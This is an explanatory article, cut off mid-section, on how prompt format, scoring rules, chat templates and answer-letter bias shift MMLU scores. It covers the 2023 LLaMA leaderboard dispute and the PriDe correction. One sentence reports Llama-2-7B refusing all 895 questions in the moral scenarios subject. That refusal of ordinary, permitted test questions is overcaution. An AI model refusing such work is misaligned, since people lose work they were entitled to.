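# How prompt format and evaluation software change MMLU scores

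## How an MMLU score is computed, and why three programs disagreed in 2023

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge for language models. Its questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each question has four options, one of them correct. Developers have used it since 2020 to compare models, and they usually report one score, the percentage of questions the model got right. That score depends on both the model and the software that runs the test, because the software sets the wording around each question and the rule for deciding which option the model chose. In 2023 three well-known programs ran MMLU on the same model, Meta's LLaMA-65B, and returned 63.7%, 63.6% and 48.8%.

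### The test and its margin of error

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The paper reports 14,079 test questions, but the set in circulation has 14,042, the number that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives in *Model for MMLU quiz*.

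One question in the US foreign policy subject is how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The options are that it (A) damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism, (B) created anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis, (C) increased support for American global leadership under President Obama, or (D) reduced global use of the US dollar. The correct answer is A.

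Random guessing scores 25%, so a score of 25% means no measurable knowledge. In 2020 the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions stayed around 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested people without special training, recruited online, who scored 34.5%. They estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. An evaluation program can use these probabilities to get an answer to a multiple-choice question in two ways. It can compare the probabilities of fixed candidate answers as continuations of the prompt. Or it can have the model generate text, by repeatedly adding the most probable token to the prompt, and read the answer from that text. The probability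 of a long piece of text is a product of many small numbers, so programs work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood.

A model may well continue the word "Answer:" with something other than a letter. The usual remedy is few-shot prompting, which places solved questions before the real one. A prompt with no examples is called 0-shot. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five fixed examples per subject, and 5-shot became the standard setting for MMLU. Their prompts begin with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by the subject, and end with "Answer:". The code then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer.

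An evaluation harness is software that turns questions into prompts, runs a model on them and computes a score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, maintains a popular one, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), points out that the score also depends on how results are averaged. A correct MMLU score gives every question equal weight. Averaging the 57 subject scores instead gives small subjects as much weight as large ones and can change the result by several points.

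Any score depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, that is 0.4 percentage points on all 14,042 questions and 1.4 points on a sample of 1,000. Biderman and colleagues print margins of 0.7 to 0.8 points beside full MMLU scores, which is about two standard errors. (The harness used to report standard errors that were too large for MMLU, until EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* announced a corrected formula.) The standard error accounts only for the choice of questions. When two programs put the same 14,042 questions to the same model, any gap between their scores has to come from the programs.

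### The gap on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran a public ranking of open models called the Open LLM Leaderboard. It computed the scores with EleutherAI's harness, and MMLU was one of its four tests. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) had reported an MMLU score of 63.4% for the 65-billion-parameter version of the model. The harness produced a score of 48.8%, more than thirty standard errors lower, and the leaderboard ranked that model below Falcon-40B, a smaller model from Abu Dhabi. Users complained, and one discussion thread on the leaderboard's site, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, opens with a link to a tweet of June 9, 2023.

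MMLU should have been easy to score consistently because it came with a procedure and code, whereas many older tests predate the prompting of language models and left later users to invent a procedure. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the disagreement to different versions of MMLU's code. The LLaMA team had adapted the original program, which MMLU's creators had released. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's rewrite. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a collection of tests from Stanford, had a third version. Hugging Face ran all three on eight models, with five examples in each prompt.

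| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic line | yes | yes, with an extra space | no |
| Label before the question | none | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | none | none | "Choices:" |
| End of the prompt | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |
| The model's answer is | the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D | the letter that the model writes | the most probable whole answer |

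The original code uses letter scoring, HELM generated-answer scoring and the old harness full-answer scoring. All three programs show the model the four options.

For the question about the 2008 crisis, a model's most probable next token after "Answer:" might be "It", at 30%, perhaps because every option begins with that word. The letters A, B, C and D might have probabilities of 12%, 8%, 5% and 4%. These figures and those in the next table are invented; in Hugging Face's own illustration, the stray word was "Zygote". This example ignores the small differences between the prompts for now.

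The original code ignores "It". Among the four letters A has the highest probability, so the model gets the point. Under HELM the model writes "It", which is not a letter, and gets nothing. The harness needs more arithmetic. For each option it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, from the letter to the last word:

| Option | Log-probability of the letter | Log-probability of the rest | Sum | Characters | Sum per character |
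|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.12 | −6.00 | −8.12 | 74 | −0.110 |
| B | −2.53 | −6.50 | −9.03 | 68 | −0.133 |
| C | −3.00 | −7.00 | −10.00 | 76 | −0.132 |
| D | −3.22 | −3.50 | −6.72 | 41 | −0.164 |

D has the highest sum, so the model loses the point, even though D's letter was the least probable of the four. D wins because it is short, and each additional token adds another negative number to the sum. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes this bias towards short answers and a way to correct it by dividing the sum by the answer's length in bytes (for plain English text, in characters). With that correction, A wins again. For its multiple-choice tasks, the harness reported accuracy both without the correction, as "acc", and with it, as "acc_norm". Hugging Face mentioned length correction as an option but did not specify whether its published scores used it.

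Sources differ on what exactly the harness counted as a whole answer. Hugging Face describes the letter followed by the text of the option. In another thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported in...*, a commenter speaking for the harness gave an example in which the target was the text alone, "4", where the original code would look for "B". By the commenter's account, the solved examples in the prompt also ended with the option's text instead of its letter, which would be another difference between the programs.

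### Reading the scores

Hugging Face's results, converted to percentages and sorted by the original code's score, were these:

| Model | HELM | Harness | Original | Harness minus original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 | −14.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 | −12.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 | −9.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 | −0.9 |
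| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 | +7.1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 | +7.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 | +9.6 |

The original code reproduces the LLaMA paper's scores to within 0.6 points for all four sizes, so the published numbers were sound for the method used. Falcon-40B ranks first under the harness but third, behind LLaMA-30B, under both of the other programs. Five of the 28 possible pairs of models change order between the original code and the harness. These changes contradict, at least for these models, one thread participant's argument that absolute scores hardly matter because every model gets the same prompt and the relative order stays the same.

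HELM and the original code both look for a letter, and their scores differ by at most 2.4 points on any model. The harness gives strong models lower scores and weak models higher ones, which narrows the gap between best and worst from 38 points to 19. GPT-NeoX-20B scores close to chance when it has to produce a letter but reaches 33.3% on whole answers. A plausible explanation is that the model can sometimes identify the right answer but cannot reliably connect it to a letter. Letter scoring would then measure the ability to handle the format as well as the ability to identify the answer, and a weak model may fail because of the format.

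Hugging Face also suspected that comparing only the four letters helps less capable models too much, because it rules out every other reply. Its own results give little support to this. The three weakest models get their lowest scores, or nearly their lowest, under the original code, and HELM's stricter requirement barely lowers their scores.

Five of the eight models scored higher under HELM than under the original code, which could not happen if the scoring rule were the only difference. A letter that is the most probable of all tokens is also the most probable of the four letters, so given the same prompt and the same tokens, a model that gets a question right under HELM also gets it right under the original code. HELM's lead of 2.4 points on Falcon-7B and 1.3 on Falcon-40B must therefore have another cause. Possible causes include the label "Question:", the extra space, and the order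 of the five examples. Hugging Face noted that this order can vary between programs but did not investigate it.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the topic line, both labels and the scoring rule all changed between the original code and the harness, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the 14.8 points that LLaMA-65B lost. Separating their effects takes experiments that change one thing at a time, which other researchers ran later. HELM's own paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), had already compared a different pair of methods, showing all the options together and scoring each option separately after the question. It found that the choice of method significantly changed accuracy, and it found no method that was best on every test.

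The table also casts doubt on a comparison in the LLaMA paper. Touvron and colleagues list GPT-NeoX-20B at 33.6%, just behind LLaMA-7B at 35.1%. The LLaMA-7B score exactly matches the one from the original code. The GPT-NeoX-20B score is close to the harness's 33.3% and far from the original code's 26.2%, and Touvron and colleagues don't give its source in their discussion of MMLU. If it came from the harness, the two scores were computed differently, and using the original code for both would have widened the gap from 1.5 points to about 9.

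### The repair of the harness

While Hugging Face was preparing its analysis, the contributor ollmer rewrote the harness's MMLU task to follow the original code. The harness's file on the task lists this change as pull request 497, "switch to original implementation". According to *Why MMLU is so much lower*, the new code gave LLaMA-13B 46.9%, which matched its published score, and LLaMA-7B 32.2%, which was 2.9 points below its published score.

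Small gaps like these may never close completely. The person who wrote the MMLU evaluation for the LLaMA paper explained the prompt in the thread and added that the results were not fully deterministic even on the same code, and that they also depended on how much text the model could take in at once. With five solved examples before the question, some prompts are very long, and the program cuts text from the left of those prompts. Another commenter warned that a program that cuts from the right would remove the question itself. The commenter from the harness's side was unhappy about the dispute and said the choice between the two set-ups should make no difference: "if it does matter that's a condemnation of our eval benchmarks".

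A second fault affected LLaMA in particular. Participants in *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* reported that the harness version behind the leaderboard handled LLaMA's tokens wrongly, and that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by around 5 points on average. They said only that the problem lay in how the harness encoded the prompt and the candidate answer. It probably converted the two into tokens separately and then joined the results. Splitting a text before converting it can change the tokens, as a programmer found with other software in *Tokenization*, a question on Hugging Face's forum. The model would then have been scoring answers in a form that was rare in its training data. Pull request 531, "Fix LLaMA tokenization issue", corrected the fault. EleutherAI's release notes list it under version 0.4.0, which EleutherAI (2023) dates to December 4 of that year, but the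 correction was available months earlier to anyone who used the latest code.

It is hard to say how much of LLaMA's loss came from this fault. The thread reports a score of 63.7% for LLaMA-65B on the later version, which is 14.9 points above the harness score in Hugging Face's table and about three times the average gain reported in the same thread. The thread credits the return to normal scores to pull requests 497 and 531 together, but does not measure their effects separately. In the table, LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B score within 3 points of each other under the original code, but LLaMA-30B scores 12.7 points lower under the harness and Falcon-40B only 3.1 points lower. A fault that affected only LLaMA would produce this pattern, but so would a real difference in how the two models respond to full-answer scoring.

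Participants in the same thread brought up another program, by a researcher named Yao, which gave LLaMA-65B about 63% and Falcon-40B 49%. Hugging Face objected that Yao's code had the models generate their answers, whereas the original program compares log-likelihoods. That can hardly be the full explanation, because HELM also has models generate their answers and gave Falcon-40B 57.1%.

Hugging Face re-ran its models on the repaired harness and updated the leaderboard with the new scores. The original method is now the harness's default for MMLU. The harness also offers a version in which the model writes the letter and another that scores each option separately as a continuation of the question. When Stanford re-tested the major models with HELM in 2024, it still scored the letters the models wrote. Researchers still use leaderboard results as data. For example, *LLM Benchmarking via Representation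 Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses the MMLU answers of 4,272 models, all from 5-shot prompts that begin with the topic line the old harness had left out.

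## How the prompt and the scoring rule move the score

Since the three-way comparison of 2023, researchers have kept the model and the questions fixed and changed one part of the procedure at a time. The effect on MMLU scores ranges from under 2 points to 56, and the same change can raise one model's score and lower another's.

### The four scoring rules

Three of the four rules in common use compare log-likelihoods. If x is a prompt and y is a text of m tokens, the log-likelihood of y is

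log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one token after everything before it. Write q for a prompt with the question alone, x for a prompt that also lists the options, and aᵢ for the text of option i. The model's answer is then:

- under letter scoring, the letter L among A, B, C and D with the highest log P(L | x);
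- under full-answer scoring, the option with the highest log P(aᵢ | x), sometimes divided by the length of aᵢ;
- under cloze scoring, the option with the highest log P(aᵢ | q), usually divided by the length of aᵢ;
- under generated-answer scoring, whatever option a program or another model reads from the reply that the model writes to x.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the formats with a school science question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Letter scoring compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D after "Answer:". Full-answer scoring compares the probabilities of the four words after the same prompt. Cloze scoring also compares the four words, but the prompt doesn't list them.

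According to Biderman and colleagues, aᵢ in the old EleutherAI harness was the option's text without its letter. This agrees with the commenter in the 2023 thread but differs from Hugging Face's description. Biderman and colleagues also point out that many companies do not let outsiders see their models' probabilities, so outsiders can score those models only by their generated answers.

Dividing an answer's log-likelihood by its number of tokens or characters offsets the bias of raw sums towards short answers. Another correction, based on pointwise mutual information, subtracts the log-likelihood that the same answer has after the bare word "Answer:", so that an unusual phrase doesn't lose to a common one just for being unusual. Gu and colleagues tried these corrections on MMLU with 15 models. Cloze accuracy averaged 39.5% with no correction, 41.9% when divided by tokens, and 42.2% with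 either division by characters or mutual information. The corrections therefore added 2.4 to 2.7 points, and the choice among them hardly mattered on average.

Answer length should matter less under full-answer scoring because the prompt already lists the options. Once the first few tokens identify which option the model is repeating, the remaining tokens have probabilities close to one and add almost nothing to the sum of log-probabilities.

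### Letters against answer text

Biderman and colleagues tested letter against full-answer scoring on five base models, which are models trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. They used the same 0-shot prompts for both rules and changed only the candidate answers. Gu and colleagues compared letter with cloze scoring, 5-shot, while developing OLMES, an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI. This table combines results from both, in percent:

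| Model | Letter, 0-shot | Full answer, 0-shot | Letter, 5-shot | Cloze, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 24.5 | 27.6 | – | – |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| OLMo-7B | – | – | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | – | – | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.6 | 48.3 | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.1 | 59.7 | – | – |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 79.8 | 60.7 |

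(The 5-shot columns give each of the 57 subjects equal weight. For the 15 models in OLMES, this changed the score by at most 1.6 points.)

In the 0-shot columns, as in 2023, full-answer scoring helped weak models and hurt strong ones. This time the prompts were identical, so the scoring rule must be the cause. But the weak models gained less than in 2023. Falcon-7B gained 3.7 points, compared with 9.6 in 2023, and GPT-NeoX-20B gained 3.1, compared with 7.1. The solved examples may account for some of the difference. If the old harness ended each example with the full text of the answer, as the commenter said, the examples showed weak models what kind of answer to give, which a 0-shot prompt cannot do.

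Eight of the 15 models in OLMES score close to chance by letter, between 25.4% and 30.0%, but are more spread out by cloze, between 31.1% and 42.1%. The other seven score higher by letter than by cloze. Size alone does not explain the difference between the two groups, since StableLM2-1.6B scores higher by letter (40.4% against 37.1%), while Falcon-7B, more than four times as large, scores near chance by letter.

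Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Early on, its letter score stayed at chance while its cloze score was already higher, so the model could pick out some right answers by their text before it could name them by letter. After about 400 billion tokens of training text, the letter score began to climb, and it later passed the cloze score, which levelled off. This is the best evidence that letter scoring also measures whether a model has learned to tie a letter to an option, which the 2023 results only suggested.

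That skill can account for much of an apparent advance. The Allen Institute announced OLMo-7B-0424, the successor to OLMo-7B, as a 24-point improvement on MMLU, but the improvement is 1.9 points in the cloze format. The cloze figure probably understates the progress, because some questions make little sense without their options. An answer such as "none of the above" is meaningless on its own, and a model can't compare the choices in a "Which of the following" question if the prompt omits them. Llama-3-70B scores 19 points lower when the options are left out.

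The OLMES standard requires evaluators to run both the letter and cloze formats and keep the higher score. This prevents trouble with the letter format from masking a weak model's knowledge. Llama-2-7B leads Falcon-7B by 18.2 points when both answer by letter, but by only 4.1 under OLMES, which uses Falcon-7B's cloze score. However, two scores in the same column of a results table may then come from different formats.

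Newer models usually score higher on MMLU by letter than by cloze. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families on eight benchmarks. On 0-shot MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by cloze. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the same models averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by cloze. Models that can tie letters to options on MMLU can also do so on HellaSwag, so that skill cannot fully explain the difference between formats. Lee and colleagues argue that the task matters too, because language models are trained to continue text, whereas many MMLU questions call for comparing options. Adding up to ten solved examples narrowed the gap between the formats but often did not close it.

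Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to pick a format for each question, and they report substantial gains in accuracy. They say the classifier receives the question, the options and the index of the answer. If that is the index of the correct answer, the choice of format can depend on the answer key, and the gains are larger than they would be in a fair test.

### Chat templates and the first token

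Developers further train most models in everyday use to follow instructions in conversation. The training text uses a chat template, a fixed layout with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. This template can make letter scoring fail completely.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one model, listed in Verma's records as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. With a chat template and generated answers, it scored 77.2% with no solved examples and 75.2% with five. With a plain-text prompt, five examples and letter scoring, it scored 75.8%. With a chat template and letter scoring, it scored 21.1%. The standard error of a score near 76% on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points, so chance could explain the differences among the first three results but not the much lower fourth score.

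The failure occurs because the program compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D only at the first token after the prompt. A plain-text prompt ends with "Answer:", and a letter follows that word in each of the five solved examples, so a letter is the likely next token and the comparison makes sense. A chat prompt ends instead with the marker that opens the model's turn. The model's training makes it likely to begin with something else, such as "The correct answer is" or a passage of reasoning, and to give the letter later. All four letters may therefore be very improbable as the first token. The most probable of them may not be the one the model would go on to write, and the score drops to the level of guessing.

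In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four chat models to reply with a single letter. The Llama 2 models still began with a space token, and Gemma-7B usually began by repeating "Answer:". The researchers scored 0-shot MMLU both from the letter probabilities at the first token and from the written reply. They trained a classifier to classify the written replies, and it was about 99% accurate on examples they had labelled by hand.

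| Model | First token (%) | Written answer (%) | Questions on which the two disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2 |

The letter-based answers became slightly steadier when read from a later token (the second for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma), but they were still less steady than the written answers.

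The size of the loss depends on the model. Verma repeated the comparison between generated answers and letter scoring behind a chat template on two other models, planning to use 500 questions. The gap was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, compared with 56 on the Qwen model, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. The 1.6-point gap is within sampling error for 500 questions, and it fits Wang and colleagues' finding that Mistral-7B usually starts its answer with the letter. Verma suggests several reasons for the variation, including how each model's tokenizer treats letters and what its later training rewarded, but did not test them.

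Written answers can also include refusals, whereas letter scoring records a choice for every question. Llama-2-7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, about 6% of the whole test.

### Wording and the order of the examples

Changing the prompt can change the score even when the scoring rule stays the same. Verma tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions, with the same five solved examples in five different orders. The scores were 35.8%, 51.0%, 48.0%, 69.8% and 68.9%. The lowest score came from the default order, which is the order the examples have in their source.

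The test covered only one model and five of the 120 possible orders, so it shows that a 34-point swing can happen but not how often. Verma also doesn't break down the errors. A model that scores 69.8% under one order has the knowledge to do so under another, so the low scores may come from replies in the wrong format or from a tendency to choose one letter.

Ordinary changes of wording usually move the score much less. Gu and colleagues replaced the full stop after each option letter with a bracket, added a blank line and changed "Answer" to "Correct answer". They also tried replacing three of the five examples, both alone and together with those changes. They tested five models on three multiple-choice tests, which did not include MMLU. No variant moved a score by more than 2.8 points, and most moved it by about 1 point or less. They chose the replacement examples carefully, with a balanced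 mix of correct letters, so the result is weak evidence about carelessly chosen ones.

### How much of the sensitivity is an artifact

Some of what researchers call prompt sensitivity may be a fault of the scoring, since a program can miss a correct answer because the reply begins with the wrong word. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring accounts for most of it. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, three of them multiple-choice and none of them MMLU. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they compared likelihood scoring with a method where the model writes an answer and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judges whether it matches the correct one.

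The clearest case is Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, the score expected from random guessing, to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The wording of the templates may explain the difference. Five of the 12 ask for a reply that opens with set words, such as "I have chosen option", and four number the options instead of lettering them. A rule that expects the choice at the start of the reply would fail on many of these, just as letter scoring failed with Verma's chat template.

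Newer models still have the problem. On Llama-2-7B, an older model, using the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.141 to 0.018 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. On an early Mistral-7B, the deviation started lower and fell from 0.039 to 0.010. Hua and colleagues had three people check the judge's decisions, and on ARC-Challenge they agreed with the judge almost perfectly.

The same human check limits the claim, however, because some answers still changed between right and wrong when people marked them. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, 86% of the 50 sampled questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, but on GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, only 52% did. Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite these changes, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

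The 12 templates also kept the options in the same order, so they don't test the effect of reordering. Wang and colleagues tested this on MMLU, measuring how much a model's answers varied across altered versions of a question. They used entropy, which is 0 when the answer never changes and 2 when it is spread evenly over four options. For Llama-2-7B, typing errors in the question gave an entropy of 0.63 at the first token and 0.40 in the written answers. Reordering the options gave 1.04 and 0.68. Written answers varied less than first-token answers for Gemma-7B and both Llama 2 models, and about as much for Mistral-7B. For all four models, reordering the options changed the written answers more than typing errors or swapped words did. Reading the replies more accurately removes only part of this effect, and a model's preference for certain letters or positions could explain the rest.

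When a model generates its answer as text, the score can also depend on the rule used to extract that answer. Verma scored a single set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K, a mathematics test, with three plausible rules for finding the final number and got 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. Scores also drop when a token limit cuts replies off before they finish. On the same test, a limit of eight tokens gave 0.08% and a limit of 1,024 gave 93.2%.

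Tests on 2026 models confirm that neither scoring method is a safe default. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby et al., 2026) compared log-probability with generated-answer scoring on RedSage-Bench, a large set of cybersecurity questions. Qwen3.6-35B scored 59.2% by log-probability and 85.9% by generated answers, a gap in the same direction as Verma's. Gemma-4-31B scored higher by log-probability, at 86.6%, than by generated answers read by a pattern-matching program, at 45.7%. The median gap among the eight affected models was only 2.8 points. For Primus-Merged, a specialised model, almost all the difference came from the rule for reading replies. The same replies scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the answer and 80.0% when only its beginning did.

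## Preference for certain answer letters and positions

Some models choose certain answer letters too often, regardless of the options' content. This selection bias helps explain why reordering the options changes answers even when a program reads the replies correctly. When every correct answer has the same letter, the bias can change an MMLU score by more than 20 points. It affects scores much less on the original test, where the correct answers are spread across all four letters.

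### Moving the correct answer

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. (The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024.) In one experiment they reordered the options of every MMLU question so that the correct answer was always A, then always B, and so on. They used 0-shot prompts and letter scoring, except for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they read the first token that the model wrote. These are four of the results, in percent:

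| Model | Original order | All correct at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B tends to choose A. It trails GPT-3.5 Turbo by 14 points with the answer options in their original order but beats it when every correct answer is A. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

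Counting letters like this works only if the correct answers fall evenly on them. Zheng and colleagues therefore measure selection bias with RStd. They take the questions whose correct answer is A, find the share that the model got right, and do the same for B, C and D. RStd is the standard deviation of the four shares. The four placements in the table give a cleaner version, because every question counts once at every letter. For LLaMA-30B the mean of the four scores is 53.4, and

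RStd = √[(14.8² + 0.7² + 3.3² + 12.2²) / 4] ≈ 9.7 points.

Its RStd is 8.5 in the original order. Differences in difficulty between the sets of questions also affect this result, because each letter's share comes from a different set.

Models of the same family, trained on the same data, favoured different letters, which is evidence against the simple explanation that one letter is more often correct in the training data. Solved examples in the prompt usually reduced the bias and sometimes shifted it to another letter. With five examples, LLaMA-30B's RStd fell to 4.5, but the model favoured C, which it had avoided before.

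### Letters or places in the list

In an ordinary question, the letter A labels the first option, so a model that favours A may prefer the letter itself (token bias) or the first place in the list (position bias). Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to separate these causes. The clearest results came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had an RStd of 5.5 on MMLU in the standard format.

The first test shuffled the letters, so a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A preference for a position then no longer favoured one letter, but RStd hardly changed, at 5.1. The second test removed the letters and had the model write out the text of its chosen option, so only position bias could remain. RStd fell to 1.0. The researchers concluded that token bias is the main cause and that position bias is less regular, varying with the model and the task.

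This explanation fits other models less well. Removing the letters lowered RStd by an average of 6.4 points across the 20 models, but it lowered LLaMA-30B's only from 8.5 to 7.0 and raised Llama-2-13B's from 7.5 to 9.6. For the open models, removing the letters also changed the scoring rule, because the researchers had to compare the log-likelihoods of the option texts instead.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on 11 models, moving each option together with its letter, and called the result inconclusive. RStd rose by 15.2 points for Llama-2-7B and fell by 9.0 for Llama-2-70B-chat. If position hardly mattered, RStd should have stayed about the same for every model. But the changes don't prove position bias, because a list that starts with D is an unusual prompt. Accuracy fell for all 11 models, by 1.3 to 9.7 points, so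 the unusual order may have affected their answers in other ways.

Another experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues supports token bias. They kept the letters in the prompt but switched from letter scoring to full-answer scoring, and RStd fell for nine of the 11 models. A preference for a letter should matter less when the model no longer has to produce one, but a preference for a position might also weaken under a different scoring rule.

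They then replaced A, B, C and D with œ, §, ü and the Cyrillic letter Ze, which are rare symbols with no natural order. On the full MMLU, RStd rose for ten models and stayed the same for Llama-2-70B. Phi-2 had the largest increase, from 4.0 to 39.1. Selection bias therefore does not depend on familiar letters or on alphabetical order.

To separate bias toward symbols from bias toward positions, the researchers shuffled either the symbols or the option texts and left the other in order. They used three subjects they had edited by hand, because an option such as "all of the above" can lose its meaning when it moves. RStd stayed high for most models but changed in no consistent direction. The researchers concluded that both biases are hard to remove, but could not measure how much each contributes.

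The three subjects together have only about 300 questions, or roughly 75 per correct letter. At 35% accuracy, the share answered correctly for each letter has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and even an unbiased model would typically show an RStd of 4 or 5. Chance could therefore explain many of the changes between the two kinds of shuffling. The evidence for token bias is good, but how much position adds is still unclear.

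### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

A correction can work without separating the two biases. Zheng and colleagues propose one called PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation). It assumes that the probability of a letter depends on two factors. The prior is the model's preference for that letter and its place, and the belief is the model's confidence in the text of the option there:

P(letter i) = prior(i) × belief(option at i) / Z

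Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(letter i) = log prior(i) + log belief(option at i) − log Z

The prior can be found by asking the model the question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears once at each letter, and averaging each letter's log-probability over the four rotations. Every letter has then held every option once, so the belief terms have the same average for all letters, as do the Z terms. Any difference between the averages must come from the prior. Exponentiating the averages and rescaling them to add up to one gives the prior. Dividing the observed probabilities by the prior and rescaling again gives the belief.

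For example, suppose a model choosing between two options has a prior of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and a belief of 0.4 in the wrong option and 0.6 in the correct one.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| First order: belief in the option there | 0.4 (wrong option) | 0.6 (correct option) |
| First order: observed probability | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Second order: belief in the option there | 0.6 (correct option) | 0.4 (wrong option) |
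| Second order: observed probability | 0.78 | 0.22 |

In the first order, the products are 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which rescale to 0.61 and 0.39, so the model picks the wrong option. Averaging the logarithms across the two orders is the same as taking a geometric mean, which gives √(0.61 × 0.78) ≈ 0.69 for A and √(0.39 × 0.22) ≈ 0.29 for B. These rescale to 0.7 and 0.3, which is the prior. Dividing the first order's probabilities by the prior gives 0.87 and 1.30, which rescale to 0.4 and 0.6, so the correct option now has the higher probability.

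PriDe needs no answer key. To save computation, it rotates the answers in only a small sample of the questions, averages the priors from that sample and applies the result to the rest. With a 5% sample, it takes 1.15 times as much computation as an ordinary run, and it cut LLaMA-30B's RStd from 8.5 to 3.6. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.2 points across the 20 models. Rotating the answers in every question and averaging the probabilities raised accuracy by 4.9 points, but took four times as much computation as an ordinary run.

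PriDe assumes for simplicity that, apart from the bias it corrects, the order of the options does not affect the probabilities the model assigns to them, and that one average prior fits every question. When these assumptions fail, the correction can increase the bias. Llama-2-70B had little bias to begin with, and PriDe raised its RStd from 4.1 to 5.7.

### Flip rate and skew

A lower RStd does not mean that a model changes its answers less often. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separated the two effects in tests of 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, including five subjects of MMLU. Each model answered every question in all rotations of its answer options. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes between rotations.

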